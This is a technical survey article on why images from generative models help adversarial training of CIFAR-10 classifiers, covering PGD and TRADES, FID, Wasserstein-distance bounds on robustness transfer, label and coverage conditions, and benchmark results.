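# Which properties of an image generator make its samples useful for adversarial training

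## Adversarial training with generated images

Adversarial training teaches image classifiers to withstand small, deliberately chosen changes to their input. It requires much more data than ordinary training, and since 2021 researchers have met part of that need with generated images. These come from a generative model, a neural network that produces new images resembling those in its training set. In April 2026, each of the ten highest entries on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard of RobustBench, the standard public ranking of robust classifiers, relied on a classifier trained with generated images. But generators differ greatly in how much they help, and researchers still disagree about why.

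Most of the experiments use CIFAR-10, a dataset of 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes that include cats, horses, ships and trucks. Researchers train on 50,000 of the photographs and test on the other 10,000.

### Attacks and the training that resists them

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image that makes a classifier mislabel it. On CIFAR-10, the usual limit is 8/255, meaning the attacker may change each pixel's red, green and blue values by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. A person usually still sees the same horse or ship in the altered image. The undefended reference model on RobustBench, however, labels 94.78% of unaltered test images correctly (its clean accuracy) but 0.0% of them under attack (its robust accuracy).

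The form of adversarial training that most later work follows comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Given images $x$ with labels $y$ from a data distribution $\mathcal{D}$, a loss $L$ and a perturbation limit $\epsilon$, they look for the classifier parameters $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

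The inner maximum is the attack, which seeks the perturbation $\delta$ that raises the loss most without changing any pixel value by more than $\epsilon$. The outer minimum is training on the perturbed images. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD starts from a random perturbation within the limit, moves every pixel value a fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss, clips any change that exceeds the limit, and repeats. The common CIFAR-10 recipe takes ten steps of 2/255 for every image in every batch. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) puts the compute for such a training iteration at nine times that of an ordinary one.

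Many of the strongest results use TRADES, a variant of adversarial training from *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2019). Its loss is the error on the unaltered image plus a weighted penalty for any difference between the predictions on the unaltered and attacked images.

Adversarial training does not guarantee robustness. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains that researchers can only measure the resulting robustness on a test set, with the attacks they know. The result therefore depends on how strong the attacks are. The standard choice is AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that includes improved versions of PGD. An image counts as robustly classified only if the classifier labels it correctly under all four. Unless otherwise stated, robust accuracy means accuracy under AutoAttack. AutoAttack can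 still overestimate a defence's robustness. MeanSparse, which inserts an extra operation into a classifier after training, scores 75.28% under AutoAttack but 73.10% under an attack adapted to it, and RobustBench ranks it by the lower number.

### Why robust training runs short of data

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, gave the shortage a theoretical footing. They studied two classes of points in $d$ dimensions, each class a round Gaussian cloud, with the centres on opposite sides of the origin. In the regime they chose, a single labelled example is enough to build a linear classifier that errs on at most 1% of unaltered points. A classifier that must also withstand perturbations of size $\epsilon$ needs $n$ examples, where

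$$\frac{c}{\log d}\;\le\;\frac{n}{\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}}\;\le\;c'$$

for constants $c$ and $c'$. With $\epsilon$ held constant, the requirement grows roughly as the square root of the dimension. The lower bound applies to every learning algorithm, so no cleverer training method can get around it.

Photographs do not follow a simple Gaussian model, and in a second model, with nearly black-and-white data, Schmidt and colleagues found that a simple thresholding step brought the data requirement back down. The severity of the shortage therefore depends on the data, and on CIFAR-10 it looked severe. Their adversarially trained network correctly classified almost all attacked training images but only 47% of attacked test images, compared with about 87% of unaltered test images.

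The same shortage shows up during training as robust overfitting, in which accuracy on attacked test images falls while accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that a CIFAR-10 classifier's error under PGD attack fell to 43.2% soon after the first cut in the learning rate, then climbed to 51.4% by the end of training. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the error rose from 62.7% to 85.5%. Stopping training when the error is lowest avoids this increase, and Rice and colleagues found that doing so matched nearly all the algorithmic improvements of the preceding years.

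Early stopping preserves the best classifier that the available data allow, but more data can produce a better one. In *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) found that robust overfitting disappeared when they added 500,000 images from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small pictures from the web. These images had pseudo-labels, which are labels assigned by an ordinary classifier. But the collection's creators withdrew it because it contained offensive images, and many applications have no similar source of extra images. Generated images offered a substitute for this additional data.

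### From 50,000 photographs to millions of training images

In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) argued that generated images can help adversarial training even when the generator and the classifier are trained on the same 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. The common view around 2020 was that generated samples lacked the variety to train good classifiers, but they argued that this does not carry over to robust training. Cropping or flipping a photograph yields something very close to the original, whereas a generated sample can fall between the originals and so complement them.

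One experiment tested the idea with a deliberately crude generator, a Gaussian distribution fitted to the 5,000 training images of each class. Its samples are extremely blurry. But when real images made up 80% of each batch, adding a million generated samples raised robust accuracy by 0.93 percentage points, about as much as switching to TRADES.

Researchers first train a generator on only the 50,000 training images. They also train a non-robust classifier on the same images. They then generate a set of images, typically between one million and 100 million, and store them so that they only have to generate them once.

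Every sample needs a label. Gowal and colleagues use the non-robust classifier to assign pseudo-labels. Some researchers also filter the samples. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) generated five million images, scored each with an ordinary classifier and kept the best-scoring fifth of every class. They did not filter larger sets.

The last step is adversarial training on the mixture. Writing $\hat{\mathcal{D}}$ for the generator's distribution, $\hat{y}$ for the label of a generated image and $\alpha$ for the share of real images, the objective becomes

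$$\min_{\theta}\;\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{train}}}\Big[\max_{\delta} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\hat{\mathcal{D}}}\Big[\max_{\delta} L(\theta,x+\delta,\hat{y})\Big].$$

Setting $\alpha=1$ gives ordinary adversarial training. Wang and colleagues used $\alpha=0.3$ with one million generated images. Each epoch, or training round, still covered 50,000 images (15,000 real and 35,000 generated), so it took no longer than an epoch without generated data.

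The best share of real images was 80% for the blurry Gaussian samples and 20% for Wang and colleagues' larger sets. Wu, Song and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, found an optimum of 10% for a vision transformer, a type of network that depends on large amounts of data. Under a 40-step PGD attack, their classifier reached 56.85% with real images only, 73.77% with the best mixture and 73.56% with generated images only. The three optima are not strictly comparable, because the classifiers differed as well as the images. Still, with 50 million good samples available, leaving out the real images lowered the classifier's result by only 0.21 percentage points, although the generator still needed real images to learn from.

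### Types of generator

A generative adversarial network (GAN) has two competing networks. The generator turns a vector of random numbers into an image, and the discriminator estimates whether an image is real or generated. Training alternates between improving the discriminator and adjusting the generator so that the discriminator makes more mistakes. Sampling takes a single pass through the generator and tends to give sharp images. The known weakness is limited variety, because a GAN can produce convincing images while leaving out whole regions of the real data. Gowal and colleagues tested two GANs, BigGAN and StyleGAN2.

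A variational autoencoder (VAE) learns to compress and reconstruct images. Its encoder maps each image to a distribution over short numerical codes, and its decoder turns a code back into an image. The training loss penalises poor reconstruction and keeps the codes close to a standard Gaussian distribution. Decoding a code drawn from that Gaussian produces a new image. Because the loss covers every training image, a VAE is less likely than a GAN to omit part of the data, but simple VAEs produce blurry images. The Very Deep VAE, which Gowal and colleagues also included in their comparison, stacks many layers of codes to produce sharper images.

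A diffusion model is a network trained to remove random noise of varying strength from real images. Sampling starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly until an image remains. The denoising diffusion probabilistic model (DDPM) of 2020 takes 1,000 steps in its original form. The elucidating diffusion model (EDM) of 2022 needs about 20 and produces better images by the usual measure. Most of the generated images used in adversarial training have come from these two models.

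Any of the three types can be unconditional or class-conditional. An unconditional generator learns from unlabeled images and its samples can come from any class, so Gowal and colleagues needed a classifier to label their DDPM samples. A class-conditional generator receives the desired class as an extra input. Wang and colleagues used a class-conditional EDM and took the requested class as the label. Both methods give some images the wrong label, because the classifier sometimes misclassifies an image and the generator sometimes produces something other than the requested class.

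### How researchers score generated images

The usual measure of image quality is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). To compute it, researchers pass the real and the generated images through Inception, a classifier trained on ImageNet, and record for each image the 2,048 numbers in one of its last layers. They then compare the means $\mu_r$ and $\mu_g$ and the covariance matrices $\Sigma_r$ and $\Sigma_g$ of these features for the real and the generated set:

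$$\text{FID}=\|\mu_r-\mu_g\|_2^2+\operatorname{Tr}\!\big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big).$$

A lower Fréchet inception distance (FID) is better. Wang and colleagues cite FIDs of 3.17 for DDPM and 1.97 for unconditional EDM on CIFAR-10, although they describe the two models' images as visually indistinguishable.

FID ignores labels. Swapping the labels of all the cats and dogs would leave it unchanged but ruin the training set. It also combines realism and variety into one number, so two generators with equal scores may have opposite faults, one producing unrealistic images and the other too little variety. FID doesn't penalise copying either, so a generator that reproduced the 50,000 training images would have an FID of zero against them but add nothing to adversarial training. Finally, FID compares images using features from an ordinary classifier, which responds to patterns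 that a robust classifier has to ignore.

The older Inception Score uses the class predictions of the same network. It is high when the prediction for each image is confident and the predictions for the whole set are spread evenly over many classes. The calculation uses no real images, so the score does not measure how far the samples are from the data. It also does not measure variety within a class, so a generator that repeats one clear image per class could score very well.

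### The size of the gain

In 2020, the best CIFAR-10 classifier trained without extra data had a robust accuracy of 57.14%. A year later, Gowal and colleagues reached 66.10% with the same architecture and 100 million DDPM images, slightly more than the 2020 model had reached when trained with additional real images. Most of the networks in the table are WideResNets (WRN), convolutional networks whose names include two numbers, for depth and width.

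| Year | Extra training images | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | none | WRN-70-16 | 85.29% | 57.14% | RobustBench |
| 2020 | real, from the web | WRN-70-16 | 91.10% | 65.87% | RobustBench |
| 2021 | 100 million, DDPM | WRN-70-16 | 88.74% | 66.10% | Gowal and colleagues |
| 2023 | 50 million, EDM | WRN-70-16 | 93.25% | 70.69% | Wang and colleagues |
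| 2024 | 300 million, generated | WRN-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% | Bartoldson and colleagues |
| 2025 | generated, EDM | ViT-L/2 (vision transformer) | 95.76% | 74.97% | Wu and colleagues |

Bartoldson and colleagues' 73.71% still led RobustBench in April 2026. The leaderboard did not list Wu and colleagues' vision transformer, which reached 74.97%.

Larger networks and longer training account for part of this progress, but the choice of generator also matters. On the smaller WRN-28-10, Wang and colleagues reached 63.35% with one million EDM images, while Gowal and colleagues had needed 100 million DDPM images to reach 63.38%. Wang and colleagues credit EDM's better image quality, but their images also differed in having built-in class labels and having been filtered. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) doubt that image quality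 is the essential factor, citing earlier evidence that diffusion samples are easier to classify than real photographs.

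## Theory: how far robustness carries over from generated to real images

Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021) proved in *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* that the robustness a classifier loses in going from generated to real images is at most the distance between the two distributions, measured class by class. Their result holds for any proxy distribution, meaning any distribution that stands in for the real data, whether or not it comes from a generator.

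### Average robustness and its three parts

The theorem concerns average robustness, which is different from robust accuracy. Take a classifier $h$ and a way $d$ of measuring the distance between two images. For each labelled image, find the nearest point that $h$ assigns to a wrong class and record how far away it is. An image that $h$ already misclassifies counts as zero. Average robustness on a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ is the mean of these distances:

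$$\text{Rob}(h,\mathcal{D})=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\inf_{x':\,h(x')\neq y} d(x,x')\Big].$$

Now let $\hat{\mathcal{D}}$ be the generator's distribution and $S$ the finite set of generated images used for training. Robustness on real data splits into three parts:

$$\text{Rob}(h,\mathcal{D})=\text{Rob}(h,S)+\big[\text{Rob}(h,\hat{\mathcal{D}})-\text{Rob}(h,S)\big]+\big[\text{Rob}(h,\mathcal{D})-\text{Rob}(h,\hat{\mathcal{D}})\big].$$

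Robustness on real data equals robustness on the training images plus two differences. The first is the difference in robustness between fresh samples from the same generator and the training images. Its average size over training sets is the generalization penalty. The second is the difference in robustness between real data and the generator's samples, and its average size is the distribution-shift penalty. On average, robustness on real data is therefore at least the training robustness minus the two penalties.

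Drawing more samples reduces the generalization penalty, and samples are easy to generate. But more samples do not reduce the difference between the generator's distribution and the real one, so with enough samples the shift penalty can become the main obstacle. Sehwag and colleagues therefore concentrate on the shift penalty and look for an upper limit on it that does not depend on the classifier.

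### The bound and its proof

The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance over which one must move the points of one distribution to turn it into the other. The conditional Wasserstein distance applies this within each class and then averages over the classes:

$$\text{cwd}(\mathcal{D},\hat{\mathcal{D}})=\mathbb{E}_{y}\Big[\inf_{J_y}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\hat{x})\sim J_y}\,d(x,\hat{x})\Big],$$

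where $J_y$ ranges over all ways of pairing real images of class $y$ with generated images of class $y$. Because cats may only pair with cats, this distance, unlike FID, increases when labels are swapped.

Theorem 1 of Sehwag and colleagues assumes that each class is equally common in the two distributions. Then, for every classifier $h$,

$$\big|\text{Rob}(h,\mathcal{D})-\text{Rob}(h,\hat{\mathcal{D}})\big|\le\text{cwd}(\mathcal{D},\hat{\mathcal{D}}).$$

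The proof needs little more than the triangle inequality. Write $r(x,y)$ for the distance from $x$ to the nearest point that $h$ does not assign to class $y$. Starting from a real image $x$, one way to reach such a point is to go first to a generated image $\hat{x}$ of the same class and then from $\hat{x}$ to its own nearest misclassified point. The direct route cannot be longer, so

$$r(x,y)\le d(x,\hat{x})+r(\hat{x},y).$$

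Within each class, we pair real images with generated ones so that the average distance between paired images is as small as possible, then average both sides of the inequality over all pairs. The left side becomes average robustness on real data. On the right, the first term becomes the conditional Wasserstein distance, and the second becomes average robustness on generated data because the class frequencies match. Hence $\text{Rob}(h,\mathcal{D})\le\text{cwd}(\mathcal{D},\hat{\mathcal{D}})+\text{Rob}(h,\hat{\mathcal{D}})$. Swapping the real and generated images gives the same inequality with $\mathcal{D}$ and $\hat{\mathcal{D}}$ exchanged, which completes the proof.

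Sehwag and colleagues checked the theorem on artificial data, where they could calculate the distance. They modelled ten classes as normal distributions in 128 dimensions, trained a small convolutional network robustly on them, and then changed the means and covariances to create proxy distributions. The change in average robustness stayed below the bound. The underlying distribution of real photographs is unknown, and the distance is hard to estimate from samples, so they replaced it with ARC, a measure based on how well a robustly trained network can distinguish real from generated images.

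In practice, researchers usually train on a mixture of real and generated data. If real data make up a share $p$ of the mixture, the bound on the shift penalty falls to $(1-p)\,\text{cwd}(\mathcal{D},\hat{\mathcal{D}})$, because only the generated share has to be moved to match the real distribution. *Beyond Real Data* (2025) derives a similar term for ordinary training. There, the extra error grows with the weight on generated data times a Wasserstein distance, provided that the loss does not change too abruptly from one input to the next.

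Sehwag and colleagues expect $p$ to be very small, since generated images usually far outnumber real ones, and conclude that including the real data hardly changes the bound. But their training objective gives the real images a weight of 0.4, which would lower the bound by 40%. The mixture result also overstates the value of real data. It would favour $p=1$, where the shift penalty is zero, but a classifier trained only on 50,000 photographs incurs the full generalization penalty.

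No tighter bound than Theorem 1 holds for all classifiers and distributions. Given a classifier and a real distribution, Sehwag and colleagues construct a proxy distribution that meets the bound exactly by moving every point the same fraction of the way towards its nearest misclassified point. They construct this worst case for a particular classifier, so some training method might still produce classifiers that lose much less robustness on average. They leave finding one as an open question.

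### A one-dimensional example

Suppose the real data are two points on a line, one class at −2 and the other at +2, and the classifier's threshold is at 0. Both points are 2 away from the threshold, so average robustness is 2. The table adds two generators. Its last column shows the share of points that the classifier still labels correctly when an attacker can move each point by up to 1.6.

| Data | Class positions | Average robustness | Conditional Wasserstein distance from real data | Accuracy at perturbation size 1.6 |
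|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | −2 and +2 | 2.0 | 0 | 100% |
| Generated, both classes closer to the threshold | −1.5 and +1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0% |
| Generated, both classes shifted right | −1.5 and +2.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 50% |

When both classes lie closer to the threshold, average robustness differs by 0.5, which equals the distance between the distributions. This is the worst-case construction, with each point moved a quarter of the way to the threshold. When both classes shift right, one point loses 0.5 and the other gains 0.5. Average robustness stays at 2.0, but the bound is still 0.5, so it is loose here. Two generators at the same distance from the real data can therefore affect average robustness quite differently, depending on whether their errors move samples towards the decision boundary.

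### From average distance to robust accuracy

Theorem 1 cannot directly predict a result under AutoAttack because it bounds the change in a mean distance, whereas robust accuracy is the share of images whose distance exceeds a fixed limit. As the last column of the table shows, the shifted generator has only half the accuracy of the real data at size 1.6, even though its average robustness is the same.

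The same thing can happen after training. A classifier trained on the shifted points might place its threshold midway between them, at 0.5. Each generated point is then 2 from the threshold, and the real points are 2.5 and 1.5 from it. Average robustness is 2.0 on both generated and real data, so the shift penalty is zero, but accuracy under perturbations of size 1.6 falls from 100% on generated data to 50% on real data.

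Campi, Carè and colleagues (2025) show in *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* that, for a fixed perturbation size $R$, the error rate on a shifted distribution is at most the adversarial error rate on the original distribution plus the Wasserstein distance divided by $R$. This follows from pairing the points of the two distributions. The share of pairs more than $R$ apart is at most the average distance divided by $R$. In every other pair, an attacker could move the original point to the shifted point, so an error on the shifted point also counts as an adversarial error on the original.

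The argument extends to robust accuracy, abbreviated RA here, at perturbation size $\epsilon$:

$$\text{RA}_{\text{real}}(\epsilon)\ge\text{RA}_{\text{generated}}(\epsilon+R)-\frac{\text{cwd}(\mathcal{D},\hat{\mathcal{D}})}{R}.$$

A classifier must therefore withstand larger perturbations on generated images than it will face on real ones. The guarantee is also vacuous unless the distance between the distributions is smaller than $R$. For the generator at ±1.5 with the threshold at 0, choosing $R=1$ guarantees only 50% accuracy on real data under perturbations of size 0.4, although the true accuracy is 100%.

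In Theorem 1, a generated image's class is the label attached to it, even if that label is wrong. Suppose a generator placed its points exactly at −2 and +2, but a tenth of the points at each position carried the other class's label. The images would match the real ones perfectly, but the conditional Wasserstein distance would be 0.4, because the mislabelled tenth would have to move a distance of 4. Calculating the distance as if all pseudo-labels were correct would underestimate it. Unequal class frequencies are easier to deal with, since researchers can sample the same number of images for every class.

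### Why closeness alone is not enough

Even a tiny Wasserstein distance between the real and generated distributions does not guarantee that ordinary accuracy carries over from generated to real images. Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026), in *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?*, consider distributions that are arbitrarily close but do not overlap. A sufficiently flexible classifier can then be nearly perfect on generated data and wrong almost everywhere on real data, and no amount of generated data would reveal the problem.

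They also built such a classifier for photographs. They captioned real ImageNet images of four kinds of big cat and four kinds of bear, and prompted four current image generators with the captions to produce 32,200 counterparts. One network separated the real images from the generated ones almost perfectly. Another, trained on generated images with correct labels and real images with inverted labels, reached an error of at most 0.5% on generated images and 99.25% on real ones.

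This does not contradict Theorem 1. A classifier that is wrong on every real image has an average robustness of zero there, so its average robustness on generated images cannot exceed the conditional Wasserstein distance. It must change its answer between a generated image and its real counterpart, and the gap between them is small. A classifier that is more robust than this on generated images therefore cannot be wrong on every real one. Odunlami and colleagues similarly recover a guarantee by limiting how fast the classifier's output and the true class probabilities can change between inputs. The excess error on real data is then at most the probability that a real image falls outside the reach of correctly classified generated ones.

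Adversarial training encourages this kind of stability, but on CIFAR-10 only within 8/255 of each training image. Whether that distance is as large as the gap between generated and real images depends on the generator.

The worst case is also far from typical. Odunlami and colleagues trained 90 network architectures on generated images alone and found that, for each generator, errors on real and generated test images were strongly correlated, with an $r^2$ of up to 0.92. A bound on test error in *Provably Improving Generalization of Few-Shot Models with Synthetic Data* (2025) may explain this, because it depends on how differently the trained model responds to real and generated images. Differences that don't affect the model's response don't raise the bound, even if another network could easily detect them.

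### When generated data improve on real data alone

All of these results compare one classifier on two distributions. Deciding whether to use a generator at all requires comparing two classifiers on real data, one trained with generated images and one without. Theorem 1 is not enough for this comparison, because a generator also affects the training robustness and the generalization penalty. Gowal and colleagues derived sufficient conditions for a gain from generated images.

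*Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data* (Kua and Song, 2026) gives a simple upper limit on the gain in ordinary training when the generator has seen only the classifier's own training set. Generated data cannot reduce the error by more than the gap between the error of the classifier trained on real data and that of the best classifier of the same kind. The same logic applies to adversarial error, where Schmidt and colleagues' network had a large gap between its error on attacked training images and its error on attacked test images. Generated data can therefore help robust training more than it can help a task on which the classifier is already near its best.

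Kua and Song's full bound on a classifier's excess error tightens as the training set grows and loosens as the total variation distance increases. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any event. It does not measure how far points have moved. In the one-dimensional example, it is already at its maximum when a class has moved from −2 to −1.5, and would be the same if the class had moved to −200. When a network can tell generated images from real ones almost perfectly, the bound gives little information about the size of the error. But on five of Kua and Song's six datasets, generators with a larger estimated distance tended to help less.

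Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Unlabeled Out-of-Domain Data* that imperfect extra data can make up for missing labels in robust training. They extended Schmidt and colleagues' two-class Gaussian model to data that pass through a nonlinear function, as in a GAN or a VAE. With labelled data alone, the number of examples needed for robust classification again grows roughly as $\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}$. With unlabelled data from a different source, a constant number of labelled examples is enough, given about $\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}\log d$ unlabelled ones. The two class means of the extra data may be off by a constant fraction, at most a quarter, of the distance between them.

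Deng and colleagues found settings in which data from a shifted source gave better robustness than data from the original source. The distribution closest to the original is therefore not always the most useful. Ouyang, Xie and Cheng (2022) also build on this point in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Through the Contrastive-Guided Diffusion Process*, where they steer a generator towards samples that help the classifier.

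Unlike Deng and colleagues' unlabelled data, a generator trained on the same 50,000 photographs adds no new information from outside. The lower bound on labelled data also applies to methods that fit a generator and then train on its samples. Such a generator can help only by making better use of the existing images, for example because its design reflects some regularity in them that adversarial training would otherwise miss.

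### What a generator has to get right

*Why Do Artificially Generated Data Help Adversarial Robustness?* (Xing, Song and Cheng, 2022) gives the most detailed account of this possibility. It analyses linear and logistic regression, with inputs that rarely take extreme values and an attacker who can move each input by a Euclidean distance of up to $\epsilon$. Training follows the usual recipe, with $n_1$ labelled real examples and $n_2$ pseudo-labelled generated ones. The main theorem assumes that the generator is independent of the real training set.

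As $n_1$ grows, the excess adversarial risk (how much the model's loss under attack exceeds that of the best robust model) splits into three terms. The first comes from errors in the pseudo-labels, the second comes from differences between generated and real inputs, and the third combines the two.

The label cost explains why generated data help robust training more than ordinary training. In ordinary linear regression, the best parameters $\theta_0$ depend only on how labels relate to inputs. Pseudo-labels from a fitted model repeat what that model has already learned, so training on them adds nothing. Under attack, with normally distributed inputs of covariance $\Sigma$, the best parameters are

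$$\theta_\epsilon=(I+\lambda_\epsilon\Sigma^{-1})^{-1}\theta_0$$

for some $\lambda_\epsilon>0$. A robust model relies less on directions in which the data vary little, and to find those directions it has to know $\Sigma$. Unlabelled inputs contain exactly that information. As the attack gets stronger, the label cost also becomes small relative to the total error of adversarial training on real data alone.

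The generator cost has a variance, which disappears as $n_2$ grows, and a squared bias, which may not. Write $l_\epsilon$ for the loss under attack and $P_a$ for the distribution of generated inputs with their true labels. The squared bias is proportional to

$$\Big(\frac{n_2}{n_1+n_2}\Big)^2\,\Big\|\mathbb{E}_{P_a}\Big[\frac{\partial l_\epsilon}{\partial\theta}(\theta_\epsilon)\Big]\Big\|^2.$$

At the best robust parameters, the average gradient over real data is zero, so training on real data does not, on average, move the parameters away from them. Generated images can differ from real ones, but the differences must not change this average. Xing and colleagues assume that the average gradient over generated images is close to zero at these parameters when generated data dominate the training set. They also relate this gradient to the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between distributions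 that compares the averages of many functions.

One of their examples drops the assumption that the generator is independent of the training data. The inputs are normally distributed, and each coordinate correlates mainly with its neighbours, as nearby pixels do in a photograph. If a generator estimates the covariance from the $n_1$ real inputs and uses this pattern, its generator cost is negligible as $n_2$ grows. The generator is given no additional data, but plain adversarial training has no obvious way to use the pattern.

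A few samples from a poor generator can still help, because they reduce the variance by more than they add in bias. With many samples, the added bias outweighs the reduction in variance, unless each sample is given less weight. If $n_2$ doubles and each generated sample's weight halves, the bias stays the same and the variance falls. With the best weight, more samples therefore always help, whatever the generator. This fits the experiments in which training with blurry Gaussian samples required a much larger share of real images than training with EDM samples did.

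Xing and colleagues tested the weighting on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 labelled photographs of aeroplanes and cars. They used additional real photographs in place of generated images. Half showed aeroplanes or cars, and the other half showed other classes to imitate the output of a poor generator. With equal weights, 2,000 additional images gave 76.12% accuracy on attacked test images, less than the 78.47% reached with 200. The best fixed weight raised accuracy with 2,000 images to 79.57%. With 18,000 images, accuracy was 86.22% for equal weights and 87.54% for the best weight. The experiment supports the argument for weighting, but photographs of other classes, such as frogs and ships, differ from real aeroplanes in other ways than a generator's mistakes do.

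Later work extends the theory towards neural networks. *Adversarial Training with Generated Data in High-Dimensional Regression* (2023) analyses linear regression when the number of input dimensions is comparable to the number of labelled examples. In simulations with many dimensions per example, two-stage training with pseudo-labels did better than adversarial training on the labelled data alone. In *Adversarial Training in High-Dimensional Regression*, Xing (2025) also analyses two-layer networks and finds that they predict much like a linear model with a penalty on large parameters.

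## Experiments where the true distribution is known: labels, realism and coverage

The blurry Gaussian samples have an FID of 117.62, compared with 3.15 for DDPM images, yet adding them raised the robust accuracy of a WRN-28-10 from 54.44% to 55.37%. To explain this, Gowal and colleagues worked out conditions under which training on generated images is as good as training on the real distribution. They then deliberately violated some of these conditions to see how much robustness fell. Because the true distribution of photographs is unknown, they used a GAN in its place in two of their three tests.

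### Sampling from a fitted Gaussian

A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, three colour values for each of 1,024 pixels. For each class, Gowal and colleagues applied principal component analysis to the 5,000 training images to find the 200 directions in which the images vary most. They described each image by its coordinates along these directions and computed the mean and covariance of those coordinates. To make a new image, they drew 200 coordinates from the Gaussian with that mean and covariance, converted them to pixels and clipped any value outside the permitted range. The samples are blurred because the discarded directions hold most of the fine detail and a Gaussian reproduces only averages and pairwise correlations.

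The samples helped at every share of real images between 50% and 90%, and helped most at 80%. Below 50%, robust accuracy dropped. The gain is small, but ten networks trained without generated images varied by only 0.39 points around their average. Choosing the best of several shares always overstates the gain slightly, but an improvement across the whole range is hard to explain by chance.

### Four conditions

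Here, an image is realistic if the true distribution can produce it, and the labeller is the ordinary classifier that assigns pseudo-labels. Ideally, adversarial training would find the parameters $\theta^\star$ that minimise errors under attack on real images with true labels. When it uses generated images, it instead searches for the parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimise errors under attack on those images, with the pseudo-labels counted as correct.

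Gowal and colleagues give two sets of conditions under which $\hat\theta$ performs as well as $\theta^\star$. One set is for classifiers of limited capacity, which can fit only so many patterns, and the other is for classifiers of unlimited capacity.

| Condition | Requirement | In the set for limited capacity | In the set for unlimited capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate labels | The labeller is right about every realistic image | Yes | Yes |
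| Equal distributions | The generator produces realistic images with exactly their true probabilities | Yes | No |
| No adversarial samples | The generator never produces an image that lies within $\epsilon$ of a realistic one but gets a different label | No | Yes |
| Coverage | Every region of realistic images has a non-zero chance of appearing | No | Yes |

The proof for limited capacity is immediate, because the two minimisation problems are the same if the labels and the distributions are the same. The proof does not cover a generator that only approximates the true distribution, and for that case Gowal and colleagues point to a Wasserstein bound.

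They argue that a classifier with unlimited capacity can fit every generated image perfectly, even under attack, as long as no two labels conflict. The generator covers every region of realistic images, so errors in any of those regions would make the training error nonzero. A classifier with zero training error must therefore be robust on realistic images too, regardless of how often the generator produces them or what else it produces.

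The argument has a gap, because two images can conflict even when neither is within the other's perturbation range. Suppose a realistic cat sits at 0 on a line, a generated image labelled "dog" sits at 1.5, and the attacker can move each by up to 1. The generated image is outside the cat's perturbation range, so the condition on adversarial samples holds. But the attacker can move either image to 0.75, where the classifier would have to output both "cat" and "dog". To rule out this conflict, the condition would need a distance of $2\epsilon$ rather than $\epsilon$. In practice the difference probably matters little, because random sampling rarely produces adversarial images. Even strong attacks that can only query a classifier need thousands of attempts to find one.

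Gowal and colleagues use the unlimited-capacity result to explain the gain from Gaussian samples. A large enough network can learn to label blurry images without changing its predictions on photographs, so the blurry images do no harm, and the occasional realistic one helps. A smaller network has to divide its capacity between blurry images and photographs, which would explain the drop when Gaussian samples fill more than half of each batch. In their conference slides, Gowal and colleagues conclude that, given accurate labels, either the generator must produce realistic images or the classifier must have enough capacity.

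However, the Gaussian samples do not meet the coverage condition if it is taken literally. The samples of each class vary in only 200 of 3,072 directions, so almost every photograph lies outside their range. Even a Gaussian that varied in all the directions would be very unlikely to produce a realistic photograph in a million tries. In the experiment, the realistic images came from the training set, which supplied 80% of each batch. Gowal and colleagues allow for this by treating the mixture of real and generated images as one distribution with one labeller. Raising the share of real images makes the mixture more realistic and its labels more accurate, but the mixture then adds less to what the training set already contains.

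The linear theory of Xing and colleagues suggests another explanation, which doesn't require the samples to be realistic. In their model, knowing the covariance of the inputs helps robust training, and a fitted Gaussian provides an estimate of that covariance. The results of the CIFAR-10 experiment are consistent with both explanations.

### Wrong labels

An earlier version of the argument, by Rebuffi and colleagues, covered only unlimited capacity and left the question of what happens when its conditions fail to future work. Gowal and colleagues studied that question in three tests, using the MultiTargeted attack as well as AutoAttack.

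Gowal and colleagues compared seven labellers, using a million DDPM images for training and real CIFAR-10 photographs for testing. The labellers' accuracy on real test images ranged from 36% to 96%. More accurate labellers gave more robust classifiers, but even with the labeller that was 74.47% accurate, both networks in the table were much more robust than when trained on real images alone.

| Network | Real images only | With DDPM images, 74.47% labeller | With DDPM images, 95.68% labeller |
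|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 54.44% | 58.15% | 60.73% |
| WRN-70-16 | 57.14% | 59.83% | 63.58% |

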